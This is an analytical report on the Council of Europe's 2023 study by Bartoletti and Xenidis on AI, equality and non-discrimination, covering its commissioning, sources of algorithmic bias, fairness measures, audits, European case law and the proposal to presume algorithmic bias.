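# The Council of Europe's 2023 study on AI, equality and non-discrimination

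## What the study is and why it was commissioned

In August 2023 the Council of Europe published a 92-page study of how artificial intelligence (AI) can discriminate against people, how it might promote equality, and what European human rights law can do about both. In *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, Ivana Bartoletti and Raphaële Xenidis (2023) argue that automated systems reproduce and amplify existing inequality unless someone makes a deliberate effort to prevent it. They hold that technical fixes alone cannot solve the problem, because its causes lie partly in society and not only in data or code. They find that existing discrimination law applies to these systems but is hard to use, largely because people seldom learn how a system judged them and so struggle to prove unequal treatment. They therefore want states to require the organisations that build and use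 AI to prevent discrimination, in addition to the redress that victims can already seek.

### The Council of Europe and its two committees

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union (EU), although every EU country belongs to it, as do others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. The EU can pass laws that bind its members directly, whereas the Council of Europe works mainly through non-binding recommendations and treaties that each state decides whether to ratify. Its central treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 members have signed. The European Court of Human Rights oversees how they apply it.

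Two Council of Europe committees commissioned the study. The Gender Equality Commission (GEC) steers the Council's work on equality between women and men, including violence against women. The Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI) has a broader and more varied remit. The agenda for its March 2022 meeting in Rome included hate crime, the legal recognition of gender and the political training of young Roma, and AI was the eighth of ten items. Representatives of the member governments sit on both committees.

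The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, gave the two committees their instructions in new mandates adopted in November 2021. The GEC's mandate, the Council of Europe's *Gender Equality Commission (GEC)* (2021), required them to deliver a study by the end of 2023 and then, "subject to the result" of that study, to develop a "possible specific legal instrument" by the end of 2025. The equality instrument was meant to add detail to the Framework Convention, a general treaty on AI that another committee was drafting at the time.

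The study was formally meant to establish whether new rules were worth writing, but the Committee of Ministers already half expected that they would be. The same batch of mandates includes one for the drafters, the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence, Equality and Discrimination (GEC/ADI-AI)* (2021), which provisionally provides for 14 seats, two meetings a year and €35,000 a year for them. Bartoletti and Xenidis say that they wrote to support this future committee, and their main recommendation is that it should draft an instrument. The Council of Europe later dropped the word "possible" and asked for a draft Recommendation. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it does mean that the study is a case for action, and readers will have to look elsewhere for the case against.

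At the Rome meeting, the CDADI set up a task force with the GEC, appointed members from Sweden and Spain to it, and asked the secretariat to bring in consultants and consider a short questionnaire, according to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting, 15-17 March 2022 Report* (2022). A draft was ready just seven months later. The committees had good reason to hire consultants. The minutes of the GEC's bureau, the Council of Europe's *15th Bureau meeting* (2022), describe a search for someone to replace a Norwegian expert who could no longer follow the AI work. The secretariat warned that a representative who knew both gender equality and AI would be hard to find, and suggested that someone with a background in discrimination law or unconscious bias could be very useful even without knowing AI.

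### The authors and the work they built on

Together, the two authors cover that gap. Bartoletti's background is in privacy and the governance of AI inside companies. When the study was published, she was global chief privacy officer at Wipro, an Indian technology services company, and a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute. She had also co-founded the Women Leading in AI Network and written *An Artificial Revolution* (2020), a book on AI and political power.

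Xenidis, then an assistant professor in European law at Sciences Po in Paris, specialises in European discrimination law. In 2021 she and Janneke Gerards wrote *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the European Commission's network of legal experts on equality. The 2023 study draws heavily on that report, including for its list of ways algorithmic discrimination differs from human discrimination and for much of its doubt about whether the law's established categories fit. Gerards and Xenidis had examined EU law. The new study extends the analysis to the Convention, which has a different list of protected characteristics and different rules on what a defendant can justify.

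In 2018 the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote *Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Decision-Making* for the Council of Europe's anti-racism body, the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI). Bartoletti and Xenidis name it as the study they build on. With the GEC as a joint commissioner, their study includes gender equality in its title. It also adds a long argument about using AI, and the law around it, to promote equality as well as to prevent harm.

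### How the authors worked

Most of the study reviews other people's work. Bartoletti and Xenidis drew on computer science papers about bias, legal scholarship, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and many reported cases. They ran no experiments and audited no systems. Some of the cases rest on a court or tribunal ruling or a peer-reviewed measurement, while others come from newspapers and campaign groups and remain in dispute. In one disputed case, a photo booth at a transport office in Hamburg failed to recognise a woman's face. A local employee linked such failures to skin colour, but the office denied that its facial recognition software was to blame.

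The study's only original data come from the Council of Europe's *Questionnaire to member states on the impact of artificial intelligence on equality* (2022), dated 11 May. It has three open questions: what positive or negative effects of AI on equality the respondent has observed, what the authorities or others have done about them, and whether the field needs standards or further action. The respondents were members and observers of the two committees. The GEC's observers include organisations such as Amnesty International and the European Women's Lobby, as well as public bodies.

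Bartoletti and Xenidis report that more than 80% of respondents saw AI as posing risks to human rights and 40% identified a direct risk of gender discrimination. They do not say how many people or governments replied, so the 40% could mean eight answers out of twenty or eighteen out of forty-five. The survey did not ask explicitly about either risk, so someone must have sorted free-text answers into categories, and the study does not explain how. An official who wrote about ethnic profiling but did not mention women would presumably be counted in the other 60%, even without denying that AI poses a risk of gender discrimination. The figures are fair evidence that equality officials knew of the issue in 2022, but almost no evidence of how often AI discriminates.

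### Scope, status and date

The study covers every characteristic that Article 14 of the Convention protects. Article 14 bans discrimination "on any ground such as sex, race, colour, language, religion" and several others, ending with the open category "other status". A person can invoke Article 14 only together with another Convention right, such as the right to respect for private life. The study focuses on sex and gender, on gender identity and sex characteristics, and on a broad group that includes race, ethnic and national origin, citizenship, religion and language. It deals mostly with Europe.

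The study also has a stated emphasis on employment and education. The emphasis on employment is clear, with several cases on recruitment and job advertising. The education cases are thinner, and all concern software that monitors students during online exams. Policing, credit and welfare get at least as much attention.

The study uses "AI" broadly, adopting an earlier Council of Europe definition that treats it as a blanket term for many techniques, from hand-written rules to systems that learn from data. It adds that regulation should address the technology together with the people and institutions around it. It even includes an online form that shut out people whose surnames had fewer than three letters, while granting that this kind of digital discrimination "extends far beyond AI".

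The study's official standing is slightly ambiguous. A notice at the front attributes the opinions to the authors and states that they do not necessarily reflect Council of Europe policy, yet both commissioning committees approved the study. The GEC approved the draft in November 2022, according to Council of Europe minutes, and the CDADI adopted the study in 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The study is expert advice and creates no obligations for any state, but both intergovernmental committees were willing to use it as a basis for drafting.

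Although the study is dated 2023, many of its web sources carry access dates between June and October 2022, and the GEC approved the draft about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The authors did update the text afterwards, since they cite a February 2023 article on customisable chatbots. But they cover generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in only a few passages: some remarks on ChatGPT (which they call "ChatGPT3") and a longer discussion of the image generator DALL·E 2. They mainly have in mind systems that score, rank or classify people. They also discuss the EU's AI Act as a draft, because the EU did not adopt the final law until 2024. The Council of Europe publicly announced the study on 6 October 2023 in *Tackling bias in artificial intelligence systems to promote equality* (2023), and Bartoletti presented it two days later at the UN's Internet Governance Forum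 in Kyoto.

### The legal vocabulary

The study's argument depends on a few legal terms. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. For example, an employer who promotes a man over an equally qualified woman because he is a man commits direct sex discrimination.

*Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. For example, a minimum height for recruits applies to everyone but excludes more women than men. The wording of Article 14 does not distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. The Court drew that distinction in its case law, borrowing from EU law. Under the Convention, either kind can be justified by showing that the treatment pursued a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A height rule that met a real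 need of the job might pass this test.

*Proxy discrimination* is disadvantage that results from using data that correlate with a protected characteristic. An insurer that doesn't know its customers' ethnic origin may still charge more in certain postcodes. If most residents there belong to one minority, pricing by postcode has much the same effect as pricing by ethnicity. Deleting the sensitive column from a dataset therefore gives little protection. Lawyers usually treat such cases as indirect discrimination, though Bartoletti and Xenidis think some could count as direct.

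*Intersectional discrimination* involves several characteristics that act together and are inseparable. The study gives an example from Germany, where a woman shopping online was refused credit. When she asked why, she was told it was because of her age and sex in combination, apparently based on the stereotype that women of around 40 are often divorced and so have less money. Comparing all women with all men could miss this discrimination, and so could comparing people of 40 with everyone else.

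*Positive action* means measures by governments or employers that favour or support a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice. For example, an employer in a profession with few women might choose a woman over an equally qualified man. Council of Europe bodies encourage such measures but do not require them.

A *positive obligation* requires a state to act to protect a Convention right, whereas an ordinary prohibition only requires it to refrain from violating one. For example, if a country's school placement tests keep sending Roma children to special schools, the authorities must put safeguards in place, even if they never meant to discriminate. The study cites a judgment against Hungary, *Horváth and Kiss* (2013), among its authorities for duties of this kind. How far these duties reach is less settled than Bartoletti and Xenidis sometimes imply. In the study, they write that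 states have such duties "in certain circumstances", but in a set of slides about it they omit that qualification and write "Failure to act by the state = discrimination".

The study calls the organisation that designs and supplies an AI system the *provider*, and this report does the same. But the study calls the bank or public office that uses the system the "user", and the loan applicant or taxpayer the system helps to assess the "end user". Most people would take a user to be the person at the screen, and the study itself uses the word that way when it recommends telling "users" whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. To avoid confusion, this report calls the organisation using the system the *deployer* and the individual the *affected person*.

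*Algorithmic bias* also differs from *algorithmic discrimination*. Bias is any systematic skew in how an automated system treats people. It becomes discrimination when it disadvantages them on a legally protected ground without justification. For example, an online shop might find that customers who use a certain web browser pay less attention to prices, and charge them more. This is bias, but Article 14 does not list browser choice, and whether "other status" could cover it is an open question.

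## Where the bias comes from, and whether technology can correct it

Engineers can measure algorithmic bias and may be able to reduce it through *debiasing*, which means changing a system's data, model or outputs until a measured bias shrinks. Bartoletti and Xenidis trace much of the bias to society and accept debiasing only as one part of a wider strategy.

### The case for technical correction

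In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) presented a free IBM toolkit meant to bring fairness research into industry and give researchers a common way to compare methods. It contains more than 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Some of the algorithms alter the data before a model is trained, some constrain the model during training, and others adjust its decisions afterwards. A bank could use the toolkit to compare approval rates for men and women, apply a correction and measure again.

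The best argument for this approach is that software is easier to test than people. Testers can give a model thousands of loan applications twice each, once as a man's and once as a woman's, whereas a loan officer would remember the first version. Bias can also be simple to correct when it comes from too little data. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. After she adds the records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, it improves for women.

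In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried to bring such measurements closer to EU discrimination law. Their test, *conditional demographic disparity*, compares a group's share of rejected people with its share of accepted people. It then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

In an invented example, a hospital runs two training programmes. One has 80 male and 20 female applicants and accepts half of them. The other has 20 male and 80 female applicants and accepts a tenth. Each programme accepts men and women at the same rate, yet overall women make up 59% of those rejected and 30% of those accepted. The disparity falls to zero when the test compares applicants within each programme.

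It is harder to say whether the hospital should be allowed to rely on that second comparison, since it may fund too few places in the programme that women prefer. Wachter and colleagues leave such judgments to the courts and offer their test as a standard first measurement. Amazon has since added the test to its cloud services. As their title indicates, they do not think a formula can settle what is fair, so their view is closer to that of Bartoletti and Xenidis than a simple split between engineers and lawyers would suggest.

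### The case against relying on it

Bartoletti and Xenidis rely heavily for their criticism of debiasing on *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report by Balayn and Gürses for the campaign network European Digital Rights. Balayn and Gürses argue that researchers have tested debiasing on a narrow set of social problems, often using an American idea of discrimination, and that the results are unlikely to carry over to other settings. The methods also need sensitive data about people, which are hard to get.

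Balayn and Gürses object on political grounds that debiasing lets the provider decide what counts as discrimination and when it has done enough about it. For example, a company that sells recruitment software would choose the measure, run the test and announce the result. They want policymakers to promote debiasing only "for the narrow applications for which it is suited".

Bartoletti and Xenidis add that technology alone cannot resolve these biases because their source "is not ultimately technological". This doesn't quite follow. Glasses correct short sight without removing its cause, and a change in software might likewise prevent a harm that began in society, depending on where the bias enters.

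### Seven points of entry

Suresh and Guttag sort the sources of harm by the stage at which they arise. The categories can overlap.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data describe an unequal world correctly | Women have earned less than men, so a lender's system offers them less credit |
| Representation | The data contain too few people of some kind | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China |
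| Measurement | The thing recorded is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same data mean different things | Levels of a blood marker for diabetes differ by ethnicity and sex |
| Learning | Choices made in training widen gaps in performance | A model tuned for overall accuracy neglects a small group |
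| Evaluation | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve | Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two sets used to test face analysis |
| Deployment | People use the system for another purpose or misread its output | Judges use a score meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

Bartoletti and Xenidis announce five sources of bias but describe six. They cite the published version of *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, which lists seven, while a 2019 draft listed six. They omit learning bias, although they include it in their slides on the study. The omission is small but slightly awkward, because the passage is meant to show that bias does not come from data alone, and learning bias arises in the model itself.

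Debiasing tools act on data, models and outputs, so they do little about bias that comes from the person reading the output. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which the study cites, people interpreted similar risk scores more leniently for white defendants than for Black defendants, a bias that correcting the scores would not have removed.

### What the cases can show

The study's evidence ranges from controlled tests to political scandals. In one test in 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, placed job adverts on Facebook without choosing an audience. Facebook showed an advert for a truck driver to 4,864 men and 386 women, and one for an educator to 6,456 women and 258 men. The overall mix of men and women on Facebook can't explain this, since the two audiences skewed in opposite directions. The software must have responded to the adverts themselves or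 to how people reacted to them. The experiment doesn't show which, and two adverts are too few to show how often this happens. But the results show that an employer's advert can reach a mostly male or mostly female audience even when the employer didn't ask for one.

A test of Italian car insurance isolated the cause more precisely. Researchers from Padua, Udine and Carnegie Mellon compared quotes for different applicants and found that giving Ghana instead of Italy as a birthplace could add €1,000 to the price. This kind of test can show that a particular fact changes a decision, but not whether an insurer has a lawful justification or how many customers paid more.

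*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, measured errors in commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Bartoletti and Xenidis use the result to warn about police face recognition. The warning may be right, but matching a suspect to a mugshot is a different task from guessing someone's sex, so these error rates do not apply to it.

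What followed *Gender Shades* is also one of the engineers' better examples. The existing test sets contained so few dark-skinned women that a system could perform badly on them and still score well. According to the draft of *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, developers began testing on more balanced sets of faces after the audit, and this encouraged models that work across groups.

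The Finnish credit case differs because it ended in a legal finding. A company refused a man's online loan application. The equality body found that the company's statistical model used age, gender, language and place of residence but ignored his credit history. Being male, speaking Finnish and living in a rural area all counted against him. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds.

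One ruling establishes what this model did and that it was unlawful, but not how common such models are. The case does not fit the study's general theory well, because men and Finnish speakers are not groups that Finnish society has historically marginalised, and the lender's fault was a crude choice of criteria that it could simply have changed.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, social and technical causes are much harder to separate. According to Bartoletti and Xenidis, an AI system flagged more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters and treated dual nationality as a high risk factor. The tax authorities investigated a disproportionate number of families with an immigrant background, suspended their benefits and told some to repay the money. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. A parliamentary report found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information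 or misled parliament. Removing nationality from the model might have spared some families, but it would not have made officials listen to the parents they accused. This is the study's best case for looking at the whole institution, though it offers no way to tell how much the software added to the harm.

The study's account of two other Dutch cases needs correcting or updating. Bartoletti and Xenidis write that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, "was shown to cause discrimination" before a court stopped it in 2020. The court in The Hague ruled instead that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. It treated discrimination as a risk that nobody could properly check, because the system was so opaque.

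The other case concerns a Black student in Amsterdam who complained that exam-monitoring software had trouble recognising her face. Her complaint was still pending when the study was written. In October 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the university had not discriminated against her by using the software, but had discriminated in how it handled her complaint. One person's bad experience, even if well documented, may not reveal why a system failed.

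### When better data do not help

Suresh and Guttag pair their heart-attack example with one about hiring. A colleague of the medical researcher trains a model on CVs and the ratings that people gave to past candidates. The model rates women as less suitable, so he adds many more women to the data. This doesn't change the result, because the raters had marked women down and the added records contain the same prejudiced ratings.

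The draft of the paper expresses this with a few functions. One selects people from the population, and two others turn their real qualities and outcomes into recorded data. Collecting more data changes only the selection. If the recording is at fault, the data on each additional person will be distorted in the same way. The hiring team would then need a better measure of suitability, which it may not have.

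Bias can remain even when data are recorded accurately. Bartoletti and Xenidis draw on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who distinguishes injustices that make data inaccurate from those that leave them accurate. Suppose that discrimination by employers makes members of a minority more likely to lose their jobs, and therefore to miss loan repayments. A lender's data will record the missed repayments correctly, and better data collection would only make the lender more confident in predicting them.

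In the study's loan example, if the lender simply approves minority applicants at the same rate as everyone else, more of them may default and their credit ratings may fall further. Lower interest rates or protection against unfair dismissal might help more, but both are changes outside the model.

Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the tool marked women down. Amazon's engineers neutralised words such as "women", but other details could still act as proxies for sex, and the company abandoned the tool.

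So the study is right that accuracy can't be the whole remedy, but it moves too quickly from "more data will not help" to doubting technical correction in general. Facebook could limit how far the audience for a job advert may favour one sex, even if men do click on truck-driving jobs more often. Bartoletti and Xenidis propose that employers deliberately aim adverts for better-paid jobs at women. As they say, that is a political decision, but the employer would carry it out by changing a setting.

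Bartoletti and Xenidis are similarly torn about DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It drew mostly men when people asked for a "CEO" and almost only women when they asked for a "nurse". OpenAI's fix appears to have worked by adding words such as "black" or "female" to some requests. Bartoletti and Xenidis object that this treats symptoms and leaves the training data unchanged. Yet they also compare the fix to a quota and concede that more varied pictures could weaken stereotypes in the long run if enough people see them, though they cite no evidence that this has happened.

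### Why two fair measures can disagree

Even a team that wants to correct its system must choose what to equalise between groups. In another invented example, a benefits office uses software to flag claims that contain errors. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, but errors are more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 200 | 50 |
| Claims without errors | 800 | 950 |
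| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| False flags | 40 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of error-free claims with a false flag | 5% | about 1% |

The office can call the software fair because a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the software catches 80% of the errors in each. But among claimants who made no errors, those in group A are almost five times as likely to be investigated as those in group B, so a claimant in group A has equal reason to call it unfair.

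The office could equalise the risk by falsely flagging about 48 people in group B instead of 10, but then fewer than half of the flags in that group would be correct. Or it could flag fewer people in group A and miss more of the errors there. Software that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three figures as long as the groups have different error rates. A similar dispute surrounds COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones.

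The example also doesn't explain why group A has more errors. Its forms might be harder to fill in, or inspectors might have checked that group more often. A fairness measure uses the error counts without accounting for such causes.

A system that passes a fairness test may therefore still break the law. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), Xenidis and several co-authors compare fairness measures with the reasoning of the EU's top court and find that both often leave their assumptions about equality unstated. Deman (2026) similarly argues that the technical duties in the EU's AI Act deal with bias, but that discrimination law must still determine what is discriminatory.

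### Audits and the data they need

An audit can mean reading a company's documents, testing a system's outputs or inspecting its inner workings. Testing outputs for discrimination requires knowing who belongs to which group. To learn whether a system rejects Roma applicants more often than others, for example, an auditor has to know which applicants are Roma. European countries often restrict the collection of such data. When Bartoletti and Xenidis wrote the study, lawyers also disagreed on whether EU data protection law let companies use sensitive data to look for bias.

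They would rather entrust the data to equality bodies, labour inspectorates or civil society groups than to large technology firms. This partly addresses the objection that providers would be judging themselves, but it does less to address Balayn and Gürses's worry that authorities might increase the surveillance of minorities in the name of debiasing.

The study also criticises the lack of common standards for auditors, but it gets one of its examples wrong. Researchers at the University of Chicago built Aequitas, an audit toolkit, but the study attributes it to the Oxford Internet Institute and says that Amazon adopted it. The Oxford press release that the study cites is about the test by Wachter and colleagues, which Amazon did adopt.

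Public bodies have since begun to fill the gap. In September 2026 the Council of Europe published a step-by-step assessment method for equality bodies. Its *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) describes how they can identify the system involved in a case, gather information and assess it legally and technically. Equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal worked with the project's experts for two years. Their method makes the statistics part of a legal inquiry, much as Wachter and colleagues had in mind.

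### Using AI to promote equality

Bartoletti and Xenidis also want governments to use AI to reduce discrimination. Image recognition could count how often women and minorities appear in films, television and advertising. Other software could find discriminatory wording in job adverts and suggest alternatives. Developers could train translation systems on minority languages so that speakers can use public services more easily, and build diagnostic tools that work better for patients neglected by medical research.

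These ideas are sensible, but the study gives almost no evidence that they work. It reports no trial in which rewritten adverts drew more women, and no measurement of whether translation helped people obtain a service. Most of the proposals describe what AI "could" do. Automated detection of hate speech is already in use, but the study warns that content moderation can silence the minorities it should protect. It cites a lesbian organisation that could not use the word "lesbian" in its Facebook username.

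The proposals also depend on methods that the study treats warily elsewhere. Developing a better diagnostic tool for women requires more data about women and separate tests of its accuracy for them. Counting faces on television requires software that recognises dark-skinned women as reliably as white men.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a partner will attack a woman again. Bartoletti and Xenidis include it among their examples of harm, where they mention a generally favourable assessment but also several cases in which a low score led to too little protection, "with tragic consequences". Some fifty pages later, they list the same system as a way to promote equality, without mentioning those failures. Both descriptions could be true, since a tool may save many women and still fail some, and police officers working without it would also misjudge cases. Finding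 out whether VioGén helps would require comparing how often women suffer further violence when police use it and when they rely on their own judgment, which the study does not do.

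## Whether existing law is enough

Some systems will disadvantage protected groups even after debiasing, and the people affected then have to rely on the law. Lawyers broadly agree that discrimination law covers automated decisions, but they disagree about which legal concepts apply to them and whether a victim could win a case using those concepts.

### Direct or indirect discrimination

Most of the scholars Bartoletti and Xenidis cite classify algorithmic discrimination as indirect. Developers seldom give a model data on people's sex or ethnic origin, so the disadvantage usually comes from criteria that look neutral.

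Philipp Hacker therefore expects direct discrimination to be rare and largely limited to cases where people's implicit bias affected the labels in the training data. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, who wrote about hiring software, places "most biased algorithms" under indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks indirect discrimination covers many harmful effects of automated decisions, but he concedes that the law is hard to enforce. In his 2018 study for ECRI, which Statewatch (2019) excerpted, he also warned of "new types of unfair differentiation" that current laws do not cover.

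Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some biased systems discriminate directly. As Bartoletti and Xenidis summarise the argument, this can happen when a system consistently disadvantages a whole group, whatever criterion it uses. This is compatible with Kelly-Lyth's other view, which is about most systems rather than all. The Finnish lender's model is an easy case, because gender was one of its inputs. A harder case would be a recruitment model that isn't given applicants' sex but rejects anyone who has taken maternity leave.

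Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect matters more in EU law than under the Convention. In EU law, a defendant can justify direct discrimination only through a short, closed list of exceptions, but can justify indirect discrimination on the same open terms that the Convention allows for both kinds. Suppose an insurer's postcode pricing disadvantages a minority, but the insurer can prove that the postcodes where it charges more have more accidents. This evidence might win the case if an EU court classes the pricing as indirect discrimination, but would hardly matter if the court classes it as direct. The Strasbourg court would consider the evidence either way.

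In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a follow-up report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) expects judges to treat the use of a proxy such as residence as indirect discrimination, unless they find the proxy "inextricably" linked to a protected ground, which would make it direct discrimination. She thinks neither category fits well. Indirect discrimination can be justified on open-ended grounds, which may be too lenient for systems whose workings judges cannot see, but the same opacity makes direct discrimination hard to prove. Some clarity could come from a French case in which fifteen organisations challenged a benefits agency's fraud-risk score. They asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

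Nardocci (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality*, argues for a separate category of "AI-based discrimination". She reasons that people and machines now act together, that proxies have largely replaced the traditional grounds, and that opacity often hides the cause. She would build on discrimination by association, in which someone suffers because of a link to a protected group they need not belong to. She also proposes joint liability, a reversed burden of proof and an open list of grounds that covers proxies.

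Nardocci overstates the case against the existing categories of direct and indirect discrimination. She rules out direct discrimination, although her own list of cases includes the Finnish one, in which the tribunal found it. She also argues that indirect discrimination fits AI poorly because AI relies on proxies, but the concept exists to deal with criteria that look neutral. Her points about the difficulty of proving harm and finding a comparable person are stronger. Legislators could address these problems by changing the rules of proof within these categories, roughly as Bartoletti and Xenidis propose.

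### Proxies, new groups and combined grounds

Someone who loses out because of a proxy, such as location data or screen time, can rely on Article 14 by showing that the proxy strongly disadvantages a group on one of the listed grounds. EU equality directives are narrower, covering only sex, race or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. Of these, only sex and race or ethnic origin are protected in the sale of goods and services. National law can go further. The Finnish lender's model used language and place of residence, neither of which is on the EU list.

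Groups that exist only because an algorithm created them, such as users of a particular web browser whom a shop charges more, are harder to protect. Article 14 may cover them under the words "other status". Bartoletti and Xenidis point out that the Strasbourg court has accepted professional status, in *Van der Mussele v. Belgium* (1983), and place of residence, in *Carson v. the United Kingdom* (2010). They overstate these rulings by saying the Court "protected" these groups. The applicants lost both cases because the Court did not consider their situation comparable to that of the people who were treated better. Browser users could lose for the same reason.

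Sandra Wachter would extend discrimination law to such groups, arguing that people can neither see nor control what puts them there. It is hard to decide where that extension should stop, because almost every automated price or ranking sorts people into groups. A hidden profile that shuts the same people out of housing, credit and insurance looks much more like discrimination than a small surcharge for using one browser, which seems a matter for consumer law. Bartoletti and Xenidis ask which injustices the law should address, but leave the question for states to investigate.

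A system can also put someone in the wrong group. An insurer might infer from a man's browsing that he is a young woman and charge him more. Bartoletti and Xenidis suggest that he could claim discrimination by association. They say the Court recognised this in 2008, although the judgment they cite, *Molla Sali v. Greece*, dates from 2018.

The study contrasts one success with two failures in handling intersectional discrimination. In *B.S. v. Spain* (2012), a Nigerian sex worker accused the police of abusing her. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Spanish courts had ignored her particular vulnerability as an African woman in prostitution. It thereby considered the grounds of discrimination together, though it did not use the term "intersectional discrimination". In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a Muslim woman challenged the French ban on covering the face in public. The Court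 accepted that the ban particularly affected Muslim women but held that it was justified. In *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017), a single mother living on benefits could not get a permit to rent a home in part of Rotterdam. The Court upheld the restriction on her choice of residence and treated discrimination as outside the scope of the case.

These two defeats are weaker evidence than Bartoletti and Xenidis suggest. One applicant lost because the treatment was held to be justified, and the other's case was decided on a different right, so naming intersectional discrimination might not have helped either. But explicit recognition could matter for software that combines many characteristics. According to Xenidis, the EU's equality directives still do not fully recognise intersectional discrimination, apart from a 2023 directive on pay transparency.

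### Why victims struggle to prove their case

European law already gives victims some help by requiring them to prove only facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who must disprove the discrimination or justify the treatment.

The victim of a discriminatory automated decision may never find enough evidence to shift the burden of proof. A worker can ask colleagues what they earn, but someone who applies for credit online never meets the other applicants. Xenidis borrows the term "epistemic fragmentation" from Milano and Prunkl for the way such systems isolate people and stop them comparing experiences. She adds that courts sometimes demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden.

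Courts have occasionally made allowances for people who could not see how a system worked or was used. Bartoletti and Xenidis cite *Danfoss* (1989), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a Danish employer's opaque pay system. Once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a case about privacy and free expression, the European Court of Human Rights took into account how hard it was for a protester to prove that the police had identified him by facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. *Danfoss* is closer to algorithmic discrimination, but it still requires the victim to find average figures that show a disparity.

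### The presumption of algorithmic bias

Bartoletti and Xenidis want the burden of proof to shift to the deployer earlier. They argue that bias is so common in automated systems that any deployer can foresee it and should therefore take preventive measures, such as an impact assessment, an audit or certification. If a deployer could not show that it had done so, the court would presume that its system is biased and the burden would shift. Drawing on the philosopher Sophia Moreau, they add that failing to prevent foreseeable discrimination could count as negligence.

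Suppose a lender's software rejects 40 of 100 minority applicants and 20 of 100 other applicants. One of the 40 suspects discrimination, but she knows only that the lender rejected her.

| | Current rules | Presumption, and the lender took no preventive measures | Presumption, but the lender commissioned an adequate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must show | Facts that suggest discrimination, such as the two refusal rates | That she belongs to the minority and that software helped to refuse her | The same as under current rules |
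| What the lender must show | Nothing, until she has done so | That the system complies with discrimination law | That it took adequate preventive measures |
| Likely result | She loses | She wins unless the lender can justify the difference | She loses unless she obtains the figures |

In the middle column, the lender could still win by proving that the refusals followed from applicants' existing debts and that no fairer measure of risk would have worked. This is why Bartoletti and Xenidis insist, in a footnote, that they would presume bias and not discrimination. The distinction is smaller in practice, because their recommendations would then require the lender to show that its system is lawful. They describe the idea as "a provisional reversal of the presumption of lawfulness".

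The presumption also leaves two gaps. The applicant has to know that the lender used software, which private companies do not always disclose. And the figures can show that the system treated her group worse, but not that she would otherwise have got the loan, because the lender would still have refused 20 minority applicants if it had refused them at the same rate as others.

### Testing the proposal

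Bartoletti and Xenidis say that preventive measures must be "meaningful and sufficient", but don't set a standard for judging this. They acknowledge that nobody has standardised an accountable process for impact assessments and that checking for every possible bias is impossible. They hope judges can assess a deployer's precautions rather than technical choices about fairness. But a judge can hardly tell whether an audit was adequate without asking what it measured, and what to measure is one of those technical choices.

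An organisation could also use an assessment to defend itself against a claim. In the case in the table's last column, the audit may have found the refusal rates the applicant needs, but she cannot see it. The study's recommendations to publish assessments and group statistics are therefore essential to the scheme. If she had the figures, she might not need the presumption.

The role of negligence is unclear too. EU discrimination law does not normally require victims to prove fault, so negligence should only add to a deployer's existing liability. If courts began to require proof of negligence, a lender that had taken reasonable care could escape liability for a discriminatory system.

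Even a lender with a fair system might struggle to rebut the presumption, because many lenders hold no data on their applicants' ethnic origin.

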